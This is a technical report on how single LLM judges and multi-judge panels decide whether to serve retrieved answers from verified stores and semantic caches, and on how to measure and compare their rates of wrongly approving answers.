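# Using several LLM judges to accept or reject retrieved answers, and how often they approve wrong ones compared with a single judge

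## How a system decides whether to serve a retrieved answer

Many question-answering services keep a store of questions and answers. When a user asks something, the service finds the closest stored question and sends back its answer instead of writing a new one. Some bank chatbots work this way. Companies also put caches of this kind in front of large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chat assistants, to avoid paying for the same reply twice.

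The stored question closest to a new query does not always have the same meaning, so the system has to check the match before it serves the stored answer. An LLM can do this check by taking the query and the stored answer and returning yes or no. An LLM in this role is called a judge, and several judges voting on the same answer form a panel. Panels do not always approve fewer wrong answers than a single judge, although one would expect them to.

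### From query to reply

The system first turns the query into an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Every stored question already has one. A search then finds the stored question whose embedding lies closest to the query's, usually by cosine similarity:

sim(q, x) = (v_q · v_x) / (‖v_q‖ ‖v_x‖)

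Here v_q and v_x are the embeddings of the query and the stored question. The score is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. The retrieved answer is the one stored with the highest-scoring question, but the system has not yet decided whether to serve it.

The simplest systems serve a candidate answer whenever its similarity score reaches a threshold set by the operator, say 0.9. GPTCache, a widely used open-source cache, follows this rule, and *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the baseline. In a system with a judge, an LLM decides whether to serve the answer, either for every candidate or only for those with borderline scores. If the judge approves the candidate, the system serves the stored text unchanged. Otherwise, the user gets an "I don't know", a transfer to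 a human agent, or a new reply written by an LLM.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) starts with the same kind of search, but it puts the retrieved text into an LLM's prompt as background, and the model composes a new reply from it. The model may misstate the passage even when the search finds the right one. The system in *RAL2M* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by returning either an exact answer from a verified store or a refusal, and its models only decide whether the answer matches the question. One drawback, as Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, is that a cache returns a bad entry directly to the user, whereas a RAG model processes a bad passage before it replies.

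### Answers that people have already checked

LLMs sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they state falsehoods fluently. In healthcare and finance, according to Hong and colleagues, regulation requires people to validate what a service tells its customers. Staff cannot validate a newly generated answer in advance, but they can review a fixed store of answers line by line before any customer sees it.

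*Expanding Chatbot Knowledge in Customer Service* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) draws on a live banking chatbot with over 3,000 question-answer pairs in Chinese. Each pair includes about 40 alternative phrasings of its question, so that customers who word the same request differently get the same answer. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a similar arrangement for healthcare, finance and legal services, in which the system looks for a match among curated answers before generating anything.

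Checking the stored answers removes invented facts, but the system can still return a true answer to the wrong question. One verified entry in *RAL2M* gives the average annual salary of a dancer as $30,683. That figure does not answer a user who asks what a typical professional dancer earns in a year, because the question adds a condition that the entry does not address. Another entry names Leo Baekeland as the inventor of the first synthetic polymer, which does not answer a query about the first synthetic material. Wrong answers like these, which are on topic and plausible at a glance, are called hard negatives.

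Hong and colleagues observe that such a mismatch gives the user no false information and may cause "confusion or dissatisfaction". That description understates the potential harm at a bank. A case study in InfoQ, a software-engineering publication, describes a customer who wrote "I don't want this card anymore" and received the procedure for closing an investment account, at a similarity of 88.7%. The procedure may well have been accurate, but a customer who followed it would have closed an investment account instead of cancelling a card.

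### Why similarity is not enough

*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) gives two pairs of questions as an example. "How do I pause my subscription" and "how do I cancel my subscription" differ by one word and score as highly similar, but they need different answers. "Can my dog eat honey" and "what's the deal with dogs and honey" can also score as highly similar, and one answer serves both. A threshold uses only the similarity score, so it treats the two pairs alike.

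Raising the threshold does not fix this. In an example with invented figures, the store holds the cancellation question, the pause query scores 0.93 against it, and "get me out of this plan for good" scores 0.85. With a threshold of 0.85 or lower, both users get the cancellation steps. With a threshold above 0.85 and up to 0.93, only the user who wanted to pause gets them, and above 0.93 neither user does. No threshold serves only the right user. Zhang and colleagues state the general rule that if an invalid query scores at least as high as a valid one, every threshold that admits the valid query also admits the invalid one.

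Such pairs are common because embeddings capture general similarity of meaning, and a small added constraint can change the answer completely while barely changing the vector. In the bank's system, "How do I buy stocks after hours?" matched the general entry on how to buy stocks. Zhang and colleagues argue from information theory that an embedding compresses a text into a fixed number of values, and no method that compares only embeddings can recover the information lost. The main case for a judge is that it reads the text itself, which still contains that information.

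Xin and Abouelseoud replayed 60,000 chat prompts and 150,000 web searches through a cache to measure the drawbacks of using only a threshold. The figures below are shares of all requests.

| Threshold | Chat: served from cache | Chat: served a wrong answer | Search: served from cache | Search: served a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.16% | 28.1% | 4.66% |
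| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.68% | 10.9% | 1.37% |

The figures in the wrong-answer columns are somewhat too high, because a human check found that the benchmarks label some acceptable answers as wrong. Even so, the cache clearly becomes safer mainly by serving fewer answers. *TweakLLM* (2025) reports the same pattern on pairs of questions from Quora. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.97 cut the share of served answers that were wrong from about 10% to about 3%, but the cache then answered only roughly a fifth of the questions it could have.

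A threshold also doesn't carry over from one embedding model to another. In the InfoQ tests, which ran 1,000 banking queries through seven embedding models, a threshold of 0.7 produced wrong answers on 19.3% of queries with one model and on 99% with two others. Tuning the threshold for each model still left 13.4% to 27.2% of queries with a wrong answer. Filling the cache in advance with standard questions and near-misses, and keeping vague or misspelled queries out of it, helped much more and reduced the best model's error rate to 3.8%. AWS's *Best practices* suggests thresholds of 0.95 for medical, legal and financial uses and 0.80 for FAQ bots, but given these results, those values can only be a starting point. AWS itself advises operators to begin high and lower the threshold while they watch accuracy.

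Adding a simple rule to the score does not fix it either. Xin and Abouelseoud tested a suggestion from practitioners who had discussed the pause-and-cancel pair, which was to forbid matches between queries with different main verbs. The rule catches "pause" against "cancel" but misses "convert audio to video" against "convert video to audio", which share a verb. It did not make the checking model better at telling right from wrong among the remaining pairs on any of three datasets.

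### Verified stores and semantic caches

A semantic cache works almost the same way as the banking chatbot, but it holds replies that an LLM gave to earlier users. When a new query is close enough to an old one, the cache reuses the old reply. Otherwise the LLM answers, and the cache usually stores the new query and reply. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, note that LLM services keep receiving the same questions in new words, and each reuse saves a full LLM call. AWS's *Overview of semantic caching* reports that, in benchmarks, caching cut the cost of running the model by up to 86% and waiting time by up to 88%. Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba have such caches on their cloud platforms.

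A cached reply can also be wrong in itself, because nobody has necessarily checked it. Zhang and colleagues imagine an entry for the tallest mountain in the Alps whose stored answer is the Matterhorn instead of Mont Blanc. A new user's question could match that entry word for word, with a perfect score of 1, and still get the wrong answer. Cached replies also go stale, so AWS recommends discarding those about prices or stock levels after 5 to 15 minutes. With a well-kept verified store, a judge has to decide only whether the answer fits the query, but with a cache it may also need to check that the answer is true and still current.

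Some systems combine the two. Singh and colleagues at Apple describe a read-only tier of vetted answers with a second tier behind it that fills with live replies.

The harm from a mistake depends partly on what the system does when it rejects an answer. With a verified store, a wrong approval sends the customer an official-looking text about something else. After a wrong rejection, the system either replies "I don't know" to a question it had a checked answer for or uses a human agent's time. Wrong rejections matter too, because a judge that rejected everything would never approve a wrong answer but would be useless.

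A cache widens the gap in harm between wrongly approving an answer and wrongly rejecting one. After a wrong rejection, the LLM writes a fresh reply, so the operator pays for one more call and the user waits a few more seconds. After a wrong approval, the user gets a bad answer that the cache introduced. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) describes a cache for company data that is designed, for this reason, to accept misses in order to avoid false hits. In a test of 200 queries, the cache served no wrong answers and missed 7 of the 54 queries it could have answered. The other 146 queries had no valid match in the cache, but all of them passed the similarity filter, so later checks had to reject the retrieved answer each time.

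Operators accept some errors in exchange for savings, so the same paper's claim that a cache with false hits is strictly worse than no cache is too strong as a general rule. Cui and colleagues design for this case with an error budget that caps the share of queries that may receive a wrong cached answer, for instance at 1%. Fresh replies can also be wrong, but Xin and Abouelseoud count them as always correct in their simulations, which makes rejecting a cached answer look safer than it is.

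*TweakLLM* has a small LLM rewrite the cached answer to suit the new query, rather than deciding whether to accept or reject it. This may work well for a general assistant, but it shows users generated text, which a service with vetted answers is meant to avoid.

### Why ask several judges

A judge is also an LLM, so it can approve a poor match just as another model can invent a fact. Hong and colleagues call this error judgment hallucination. A service uses a panel in the hope that different models will make different mistakes. If one judge approves the cancellation steps for the user who wanted to pause, two others may outvote it, or the service may require all three to agree before it serves an answer. The judges work independently, so they can run at the same time, and the user waits only for the slowest.

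How much a panel improves on a single judge depends on how much the judges' mistakes overlap. In *RAL2M*, at least one of five judges was right on 98.5% of the test items, but on a yes-or-no question, five fair coin flips would include at least one correct verdict 96.9% of the time. At least three of the five judges were right on only 60.2% of items, so a simple majority vote often failed. LLMs also learn from heavily overlapping text, so several can make the same mistake. Hong and colleagues warn that a group of weaker, similar models can then outvote a stronger one that has the right answer.

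A panel also costs more. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that several judge calls per query can be more expensive than having one LLM write the reply, but they consider the expense justified where a wrong answer is serious. The expense is harder to justify for a cache, because its purpose is to avoid an LLM call. Singh and colleagues keep even a single judge off the serving path, because waiting for it would lose some of the speed a cache is meant to provide. Their judge runs in the background and its approvals affect only later users, so one wrong approval can reach everyone who asks a similar question until the entry expires. Making five judge calls to avoid generating one reply will often not be worthwhile unless the judges are much smaller than the model that would write it.

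## Measuring wrong approvals

To measure how often a judge approves wrong answers, people label a sample of queries and retrieved answers as right or wrong, then compare the labels with the judge's verdicts. Each pair falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the answer was right or wrong and whether the judge accepted or rejected it.

| | Answer is right for the query | Answer is wrong for the query |
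| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge approves | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Judge rejects | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

A false positive sends the cancellation steps to the user who wanted to pause, while a false negative withholds a good answer and triggers the fallback. The usual measures are all ratios of these four counts and differ mainly in their denominators.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
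| --- | --- | --- |
| False acceptance rate | FP / (FP + TN) | What share of the wrong answers does the judge let through? |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | What share of the right answers does it let through? |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | What share of the approved answers is right? |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all pairs | What share of all verdicts is correct? |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | How good are precision and recall taken together? |
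| Youden's J | recall − false acceptance rate | How much more often does the judge approve right answers than wrong ones? |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either is low. J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that approves right and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that approves wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

### The same judge behind two retrievers

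Suppose a good retriever returns answers to 1,000 queries, and 80% of them are right. A judge with a recall of 0.90 and a false acceptance rate of 0.30 approves 720 of the 800 right answers and 60 of the 200 wrong ones, so 60 of its 780 approvals are wrong.

Now the service switches to a weaker retriever, and only 40% of the retrieved answers are right. The judge approves 360 of the 400 right answers and 180 of the 600 wrong ones, so 180 of its 540 approvals are wrong, or one in three instead of one in thirteen.

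| | 80% of answers right | 40% of answers right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False acceptance rate | 30% | 30% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Precision | 92% | 67% |
| Accuracy | 86% | 78% |
| F1 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

The judge is identical in both columns. Recall looks only at right answers and the false acceptance rate only at wrong ones, so neither depends on how many there are of each. Precision, accuracy and F1 mix the two groups. If π is the share of retrieved answers that are right, r the recall and f the false acceptance rate, then

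precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

In practice π varies even more than in this example. Among the borderline matches in Xin and Abouelseoud's data, roughly 77% were right for chat prompts and 48% for web searches, but only 1% to 5% for customer-support messages that two companies received on Twitter. At 1%, 10 of every 1,000 answers are right. The example judge would approve 9 of those and 297 of the 990 wrong ones, so 97% of its approvals would be wrong. For one of the two companies, the share of right matches rose from 1.0% in older messages to 5.2% in later ones. That increase would raise the example judge's precision from 3% to 14% with no change to the judge or the retriever.

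A judge's false acceptance rate also depends on how hard the wrong answers are to spot. The rate stays at 30% after a change of retriever only if the new wrong answers are about as hard to spot as the old ones, and a better retriever may return fewer absurd matches and a larger share of hard ones. In Xin and Abouelseoud's chat data, the rule against matching different verbs removed the easy mismatches. Their checking model had scored a random right pair above a random wrong pair 86% of the time before the rule, and did so 77% of the time after it. An operator who changes the retriever should therefore measure the judge's false acceptance rate again.

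### High accuracy when wrong answers are rare

In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett describe an extreme case in which one class outnumbers the other by 999 to 1. A rule that always predicts the more common class is 99.9% accurate but useless. Similarly, if 999 in 1,000 retrieved answers were right, a judge that approved everything would be 99.9% accurate while approving every wrong answer.

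Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this in *Beyond Consensus*, where 14 LLMs checked feedback that LLMs had written on students' Python programs. Most of the judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so these wrong approvals hardly affected their accuracy. In the table below, the last three columns are calculated from the first two using that 7.5% share. The middle row represents a typical judge, which approves 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback.

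| Judge | Recall | False acceptance rate | Accuracy | F1 | Youden's J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 0.96 | 0 |
| Typical LLM judge | 96% | 75% | 90.7% | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 46.5% | 81.5% | 0.89 | 0.37 |

Accuracy and F1 both rank the judge that approves everything first and Gemini 2.5 Pro last, even though Gemini caught the most invalid feedback. J reverses the order. F1 does no better than accuracy here because its formula leaves out true negatives. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) consider this flaw fatal when both kinds of error matter. They recommend balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of wrong answers rejected. It equals (J + 1)/2, so it always ranks judges in the same order as J.

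J has a weakness of its own for a service that decides what to send to customers, because it weighs one point of recall equally with one point of false acceptance. Provost and Fawcett write the expected cost per item as

cost = π(1 − r)·c_R + (1 − π)f·c_A

where c_R is the cost of a wrong rejection and c_A that of a wrong approval. The judge with the highest J is sure to be the cheapest only when πc_R equals (1 − π)c_A. With 80% of answers right, that means a wrong approval costs four times as much as a wrong rejection. With 40% right, it means a wrong approval costs only two-thirds as much, which is hard to believe of a bank.

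A stricter judge with a recall of 0.60 and a false acceptance rate of 0.05 has a J of 0.55, slightly below the example judge's 0.60. Suppose 40% of answers are right, a wrong rejection does one unit of harm, and a wrong approval does ten. Per 1,000 queries, the example judge makes 40 wrong rejections and 180 wrong approvals, for a total of 1,840 units. The stricter judge makes 160 wrong rejections and 30 wrong approvals, for a total of 460.

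A single score cannot show both how often a panel accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, so recall and false acceptance rate should be reported together. Ullah and Serwadda (2026) report both in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, for panels that check database queries written by LLMs. They also report J, but note that two panels with similar J can differ in how often they reject correct queries and accept wrong ones.

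### Different rates under similar names

Papers on judges use similar names for different ratios. The "hallucination rate" that Hong and colleagues report in *RAL2M* is the false acceptance rate, the share of all wrong answers that are accepted. Xin and Abouelseoud's "false-approve rate" is the share of approvals that are wrong, among the borderline matches sent to their checking model. They also report an "error rate", the share of all requests that receive a wrong answer.

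| Wrong approvals by the example judge | 80% of answers right (60 wrong approvals) | 40% of answers right (180 wrong approvals) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As a share of wrong answers | 30% | 30% |
| As a share of approvals | 7.7% | 33.3% |
| As a share of all queries | 6% | 18% |

The same confusion arises with wrong rejections. Xin and Abouelseoud's "false-reject rate" is the share of rejected answers that were right. For the example judge with the better retriever, this rate is 80 of 220, or 36%, although the judge rejects only 10% of the right answers.

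Papers also differ in which class they call positive. In Collot and colleagues' examples, the judge looks for policy violations, so a false positive is a harmless reply that the judge flags, which corresponds to a wrong rejection in this report. One example compares two judges on 1,000 replies, 83 of which are violations. Judge A misses 20 and judge B misses 36. If an unflagged reply counts as approved, their false acceptance rates are 24% and 43%, but judge B has the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%.

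Converting one rate into the other takes the share of right answers and the recall. With w for the wrong share of approvals,

w = (1 − π)f / (πr + (1 − π)f)

f = r · π/(1 − π) · w/(1 − w)

If a paper gives the share of answers approved, a, instead of the recall, then f = wa/(1 − π).

Hong and colleagues report that GPT-5, as a single judge, had a false acceptance rate of 61.3%, a precision of 0.489 and an F1 of 0.602. Precision and F1 together give a recall of about 0.78, and adding the false acceptance rate implies that about 43% of the retrieved answers were right. About 51% of GPT-5's approvals in that test were wrong. With a retriever that is right 80% of the time, the same recall and false acceptance rate would make about 16% of approvals wrong. Operators can learn little from either percentage without knowing π, the share of retrieved answers that are right, for their own service.

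### What a live service can measure

The share of approvals that are wrong is the easiest rate to measure in production, because reviewers only need to check a sample of the answers that users received. Measuring the false acceptance rate and recall also requires reviewers to label rejected answers, which users never see.

Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, go further and do not use recall at all. They point out that when a cache returns nothing, an operator cannot tell whether it missed a suitable entry or had none, and in the worst case would have to compare the query with every entry to find out. They instead pair precision with the share of requests that the cache serves, which the logs record.

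Their objection applies to the recall of the whole system. A judge's recall concerns only the answers it receives, so one label per sampled rejection is enough to estimate it. For example, if the store could answer 900 queries, the retriever finds the right entry for 800 of them and the judge approves 720, then the judge's recall is 90% and the system's is 80%. Improving only the judge cannot recover the 100 queries that the retriever missed.

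The logs also record the share of answers that the judge approves. It is tempting to read this as the share that are right, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives its expected value as

a = πr + (1 − π)f

The example judge approves 78% of answers when 80% are right and 54% when 40% are right. Its two kinds of error cancel out when 75% are right. Below that point the approval share is too high an estimate and above it too low, the pattern that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes for imperfect judges in general. With r and f estimated from a sample that people have labelled, an operator can solve the equation for the true share:

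π = (a − f) / (r − f)

The denominator is J, which Collot and colleagues show is also the factor by which a judge shrinks real differences. In the example, when π falls by 40 points, the approval share falls by only 24. Dividing by J restores the full difference but also magnifies any sampling error. For a judge with a J of 0.21, an error of 2 points in the approval share becomes an error of almost 10 points in π.

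All of this assumes that the labels are correct. Xin and Abouelseoud had one person recheck 75 borderline matches that their benchmarks label as wrong, and the checker found 17 of the answers usable as they stood and another 21 partly usable. If 17 in 75 answers labelled wrong are actually right, the example judge, which approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, would have a measured false acceptance rate of about 44% instead of 30%. Labellers also need a rule for partly usable answers before they start. It makes sense for a service that sends stored text unchanged to count them as wrong.

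### Comparing a panel with one judge at equal recall

A judge or panel can get a low false acceptance rate by rejecting nearly every answer. In *RAL2M*, a debate among LLMs approved only 1.1% of the wrong answers, but its precision and F1 imply that it approved about 7% of the right ones. Panels that require unanimity also tend to reject more answers as they grow because, as Ullah and Serwadda note, each extra judge is another chance to veto.

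Adding a judge can lower the false acceptance rate even if that judge never reads the answers. Suppose a second judge joins the example judge and vetoes one answer in three at random, and the panel approves only when both agree. Recall drops from 0.90 to 0.60 and the false acceptance rate from 0.30 to 0.20. Reporting only the false acceptance rate would show a third fewer wrong approvals but leave out that the panel also lost a third of the right ones. Precision does not change, and J falls from 0.60 to 0.40.

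Provost and Fawcett's work supplies the geometry. Plot each judge as a point, with the false acceptance rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical. They prove that choosing between two judges with a weighted coin reaches any point on the straight line between them. A judge that approves nothing sits at the origin, so random vetoes slide the example judge down the line towards it. To beat random vetoes, a panel with recall r_P needs a false acceptance rate below

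f · r_P / r

which is 0.20 for a panel with a recall of 0.60. On the same set of answers, this amounts to requiring that the panel's precision be higher than the single judge's.

Some panels, such as those that approve an answer when any member does, have higher recall than the single judge. The baseline for these panels is the line between the example judge and a judge that approves everything. Choosing randomly between those two judges to reach a recall of 0.95 gives a false acceptance rate of 0.65, so a panel with the same recall that approved half the wrong answers would still be an improvement.

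Beating random vetoes is a weak test, however. An operator who wants fewer wrong approvals from one judge would give it stricter instructions or, if it returns a score, raise the cut-off. In the invented figures below, the panel does better than random vetoes but worse than the single judge it was meant to replace.

| | Recall | False acceptance rate | Precision with 40% of answers right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
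| Single judge | 0.90 | 0.30 | 67% |
| Single judge with random vetoes | 0.60 | 0.20 | 67% |
| Panel | 0.60 | 0.15 | 73% |
| Single judge, made stricter | 0.60 | 0.10 | 80% |

The fair test is therefore to tune the single judge until its recall matches the panel's, then compare false acceptance rates on the same answers. Alternatively, one can set a maximum false acceptance rate and compare recall, which is known as the Neyman–Pearson criterion. Similarly, Xin and Abouelseoud compare how many requests two caches serve at the same error rate. If both caches face the same requests and candidate answers, equal error rates mean equal false acceptance rates, and the cache that serves more requests has the higher recall.

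Whether a panel outperforms a single judge can depend on the operator's limit on false acceptance. Provost and Fawcett plot three classifiers under three such limits, and a different classifier performs best under each. A panel that outperforms a single judge with a 20% limit may do worse with a 5% limit, so the comparison has to use the limit that the service will apply.

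## Setting up one judge, and how often it approves wrong answers

A panel looks better than it should if the single judge it is compared with has a poor prompt or lacks information it needs. Before adding a second judge, an operator has to decide what the first one reads, how strict its instructions are, whether it reasons before giving a verdict, and what the service does when the output contains no clear verdict. Even with sensible choices, a single judge's false acceptance rate ranges from about 3% in one of the tests below to about 70% in another.

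### What the judge reads

The judge needs at least the query, the stored question and the stored answer, and Hong et al. and Singh et al. both supply all three. The answer alone is often too short to judge. One stored answer in *RAL2M* is just the name Jane M. Fearnley-Whittingstall, and only the stored question identifies her as the sister of an English chef known for a back-to-basics philosophy.

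The operator can also give the judge supporting documents, such as the policy manual page an answer came from. Hong and colleagues tested this with five open models that each had 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

| Judge | Accuracy without documents | Accuracy with documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 63.9% | 61.1% |
| Llama | 61.5% | 63.6% |
| Gemma | 58.6% | 60.9% |
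| ChatGLM | 48.9% | 51.5% |
| Mistral | 42.9% | 43.3% |

With documents, four judges' accuracy rose by 0.4 to 2.6 points, while Qwen, the best of the five without documents, lost 2.8. Hong and colleagues suggest that longer input and side information can distract a model. They report only accuracy, so it is unclear whether the documents reduced wrong approvals, wrong rejections or both. Mistral's tiny gain probably means nothing, because about 43% of the retrieved answers were right and a judge that approved everything would have scored about the same as Mistral.

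Giving the judges documents made a much larger difference in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026). Three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, decided whether a source document supported a claim. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 when they saw only the claim, and between 0.775 and 0.795 when they also saw the source. The highest Youden's J without the source was 0.17, and the lowest with it was 0.55.

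Hong and colleagues' judges decide only whether an answer fits the query, and the query and the stored entry contain nearly everything they need for that. The judges in the second study had to decide whether a text was faithful to its source. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not allow an estimate, although one of them gave a price range per square foot. A judge given only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, but flagged the error once it was given the passages. The operator of a cache full of unchecked replies therefore has good reason to keep each reply's source and show it to the judge, though there is less to gain from this with a verified store.

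A judge can work from excerpts of the source. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the text kept 98% of its ability to find errors. Mixing the right source with ten irrelevant documents lowered performance by 2 to 5 points. A plausible but wrong document did more harm, raising the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9. For a judge that returns yes or no, false complaints are likely to become wrong rejections.

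Some tests also give the judge a reference answer, one known to be right for the new query. Kumar and colleagues found that this helped on questions with a single right answer. On news summaries, where many versions are acceptable, giving the judge the article improved its precision (the share of its complaints that point to a real error), but adding a correct summary undid 82% of that improvement. A live service will rarely have a reference answer to give the judge, because it would serve a verified answer if it had one. Reference answers matter mainly for interpreting published error rates, since a judge that has one faces an easier task.

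### Wording the instruction

Hong and colleagues ask the judge whether the stored pair "fully resolves" the query. They tell it to consider whether the pair covers every part of the query and has the same meaning, and to answer yes only for a perfect match. They produced this wording by using 80 labelled examples with PromptWizard, a tool in which an LLM repeatedly criticises and rewrites a prompt. Adding worked examples with reasoning to the prompt made the judge slower and less accurate, so they left them out.

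Singh and colleagues, whose cache is called Krites, describe a rubric with three checks:

- The query and the stored question have the same intent.
- Names, places, times and quantities agree.
- The query does not call for fresh or personal information that the stored answer lacks.

The third check has no equivalent in Hong and colleagues' prompt. It matters most for a cache, where replies go out of date quickly, but a verified store needs it too, because no stored text can give a customer their own account balance, however well it matches the question.

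A rubric leaves less for the judge to work out, but it should also cover queries that are vaguer than the stored question, as in three of the hard negatives in *RAL2M*.

| The stored question concerns | The query concerns | Missing from the query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The type of coronavirus found in two bat species | The viruses found in those species | The restriction to coronaviruses |
| Claiming an inheritance under South Africa's Intestate Succession Act | Claiming an inheritance under "the Act" | The country |
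| The sister of an English chef known for a back-to-basics philosophy | The sister of "this English chef" | Which chef |

Nothing in these queries contradicts the stored question, so a judge that only checks whether names and places agree could approve all three answers. Hong and colleagues count all three as wrong. That is clearly right for the inheritance query, because the stored answer applies only if the deceased was domiciled in South Africa, and the user might live in Singapore, which has its own Intestate Succession Act. The bat query is more debatable, because the stored answer does name a virus found in those species, which would satisfy some users. The operator should decide how to treat vague queries and give the same rule to the judge and to the people who label the test sample. Otherwise part of the measured false acceptance rate will come from disagreement about the rule.

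The judges in *RAL2M* approved about half of the wrong answers on average, despite the prompt's strict wording. The instruction to consider whether the response "makes progress toward" a full answer may have undermined the rest of the prompt, since a response can do that without resolving the query. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues tested the other's approach, so their results don't establish which works better.

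*Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) breaks the decision into smaller ones. An LLM grades a passage from 0 to 3 on exactness, coverage, topicality and contextual fit, each in a separate call, and a fifth call turns the four grades into an overall grade. Alternatively, the operator can add up the four grades and set a cut-off on the total. Raising the cut-off makes a single judge gradually stricter, which a fair comparison with a panel requires. With Llama 3 8B as the grader, the five-call version took more than five times as long as a single prompt, so it can use as much computing time as a panel. It was still lenient. The overall grade differed from the human one by at least two points on 1,009 of 4,412 passages, and in 92.2% of those cases the LLM's grade was higher.

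Telling a judge to be strict or lenient has unpredictable effects. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 open models of up to 14 billion parameters as judges of answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions, and supplied the correct answer each time. An instruction to forgive errors and give partial credit cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 86.8% to 76.6%, apparently because it began to accept wrong answers that looked like reasonable attempts. The same instruction left Qwen3-14B almost unchanged. Strict wording cut the accuracy of Phi-4-mini from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned before giving a verdict, because it began to reject right answers. Qwen3-4B became slightly more accurate under both instructions when it gave a verdict without reasoning. An operator who changes the wording should therefore measure recall and the false acceptance rate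 again, even if the change looks harmless.

### Reasoning, temperature and unreadable output

Laddha and colleagues also compared verdicts of at most 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) with verdicts that followed up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Of the 13 judges that could do both, 8 were more accurate on mathematics when they gave only the short verdict, while 8 were more accurate on general reasoning when they reasoned first. The largest differences were on particular tasks and models. For example, reasoning first raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

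Laddha and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of checking involved, since working out what a sentence means often takes deliberation and comparing a final number with the correct one does not. Deciding whether a stored answer fits a query seems closer to working out what a sentence means, which is a reason to try asking the judge for reasoning. The evidence is indirect, though, because their judges always had the correct answer. The prompt for bare verdicts also told the judge to look only at the final answer, so the two conditions differed in more than length.

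Reasoning also takes time. If the judge runs while the user waits, a few thousand extra tokens may take longer than writing a new reply. For a judge that runs in the background, as in Krites, the delay hardly matters, and the main objection is the extra cost.

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At 0 it always picks the most likely token, so the same input should give the same verdict. Hong and colleagues use 0, and Singh and colleagues recommend it. A temperature of 0 makes verdicts repeatable but not more accurate, so a judge that wrongly approves an answer will normally approve it again on a second call. Some models that always reason before answering do not work properly at 0, and Laddha and colleagues ran theirs at 0.6. Some verdicts from such a judge will probably change between runs.

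A judge may also fail to return a clear yes or no. A model that always reasons can use up a 10-token limit before it gives a verdict, so Laddha and colleagues left these models out of their comparison of output lengths. They record unreadable output as "Undefined" and count it as an error. The best judges gave a readable verdict more than 99.8% of the time, but Llama 3.2 1B did so only 94% of the time with the 10-token limit.

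A service should treat unreadable judge output as a rejection, perhaps after one retry. If it served the answer instead, a formatting fault could let a wrong answer through. The operator should also count unreadable outputs as rejections in the test sample, because dropping them would make both recall and the false acceptance rate look higher than they are in service.

### How often single judges approve wrong answers

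In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four open models judge whether passages were relevant to search queries. The queries and human labels came from the 2019 and 2020 rounds of TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations. On a yes-or-no scale, the models rated 19% to 45% of the passages too high and only 2% to 11% too low. Jain and colleagues found similar leniency in judges of code feedback.

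These percentages are shares of all passages, so the false acceptance rates are higher. Yu and colleagues do not give those rates, but they do give Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of passages on which the judge and the human labels agree, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each says yes. κ and the two error shares together determine the share of passages that were relevant, which was about 27% in the 2019 set and 15% in the 2020 set. The last two columns below are derived from the 2019 figure.

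| Judge | Wrongly approved, as a share of all passages | False acceptance rate | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.8% | 52% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.5% | 29% | 72% |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.6% | 28% | 77% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.8% | 26% | 59% |

The 2020 passages give similar rates, from 22% to 52%. Llama has the lowest false acceptance rate in the table, but mainly because it approves fewer answers, right or wrong. Qwen has nearly the same rate and much higher recall.

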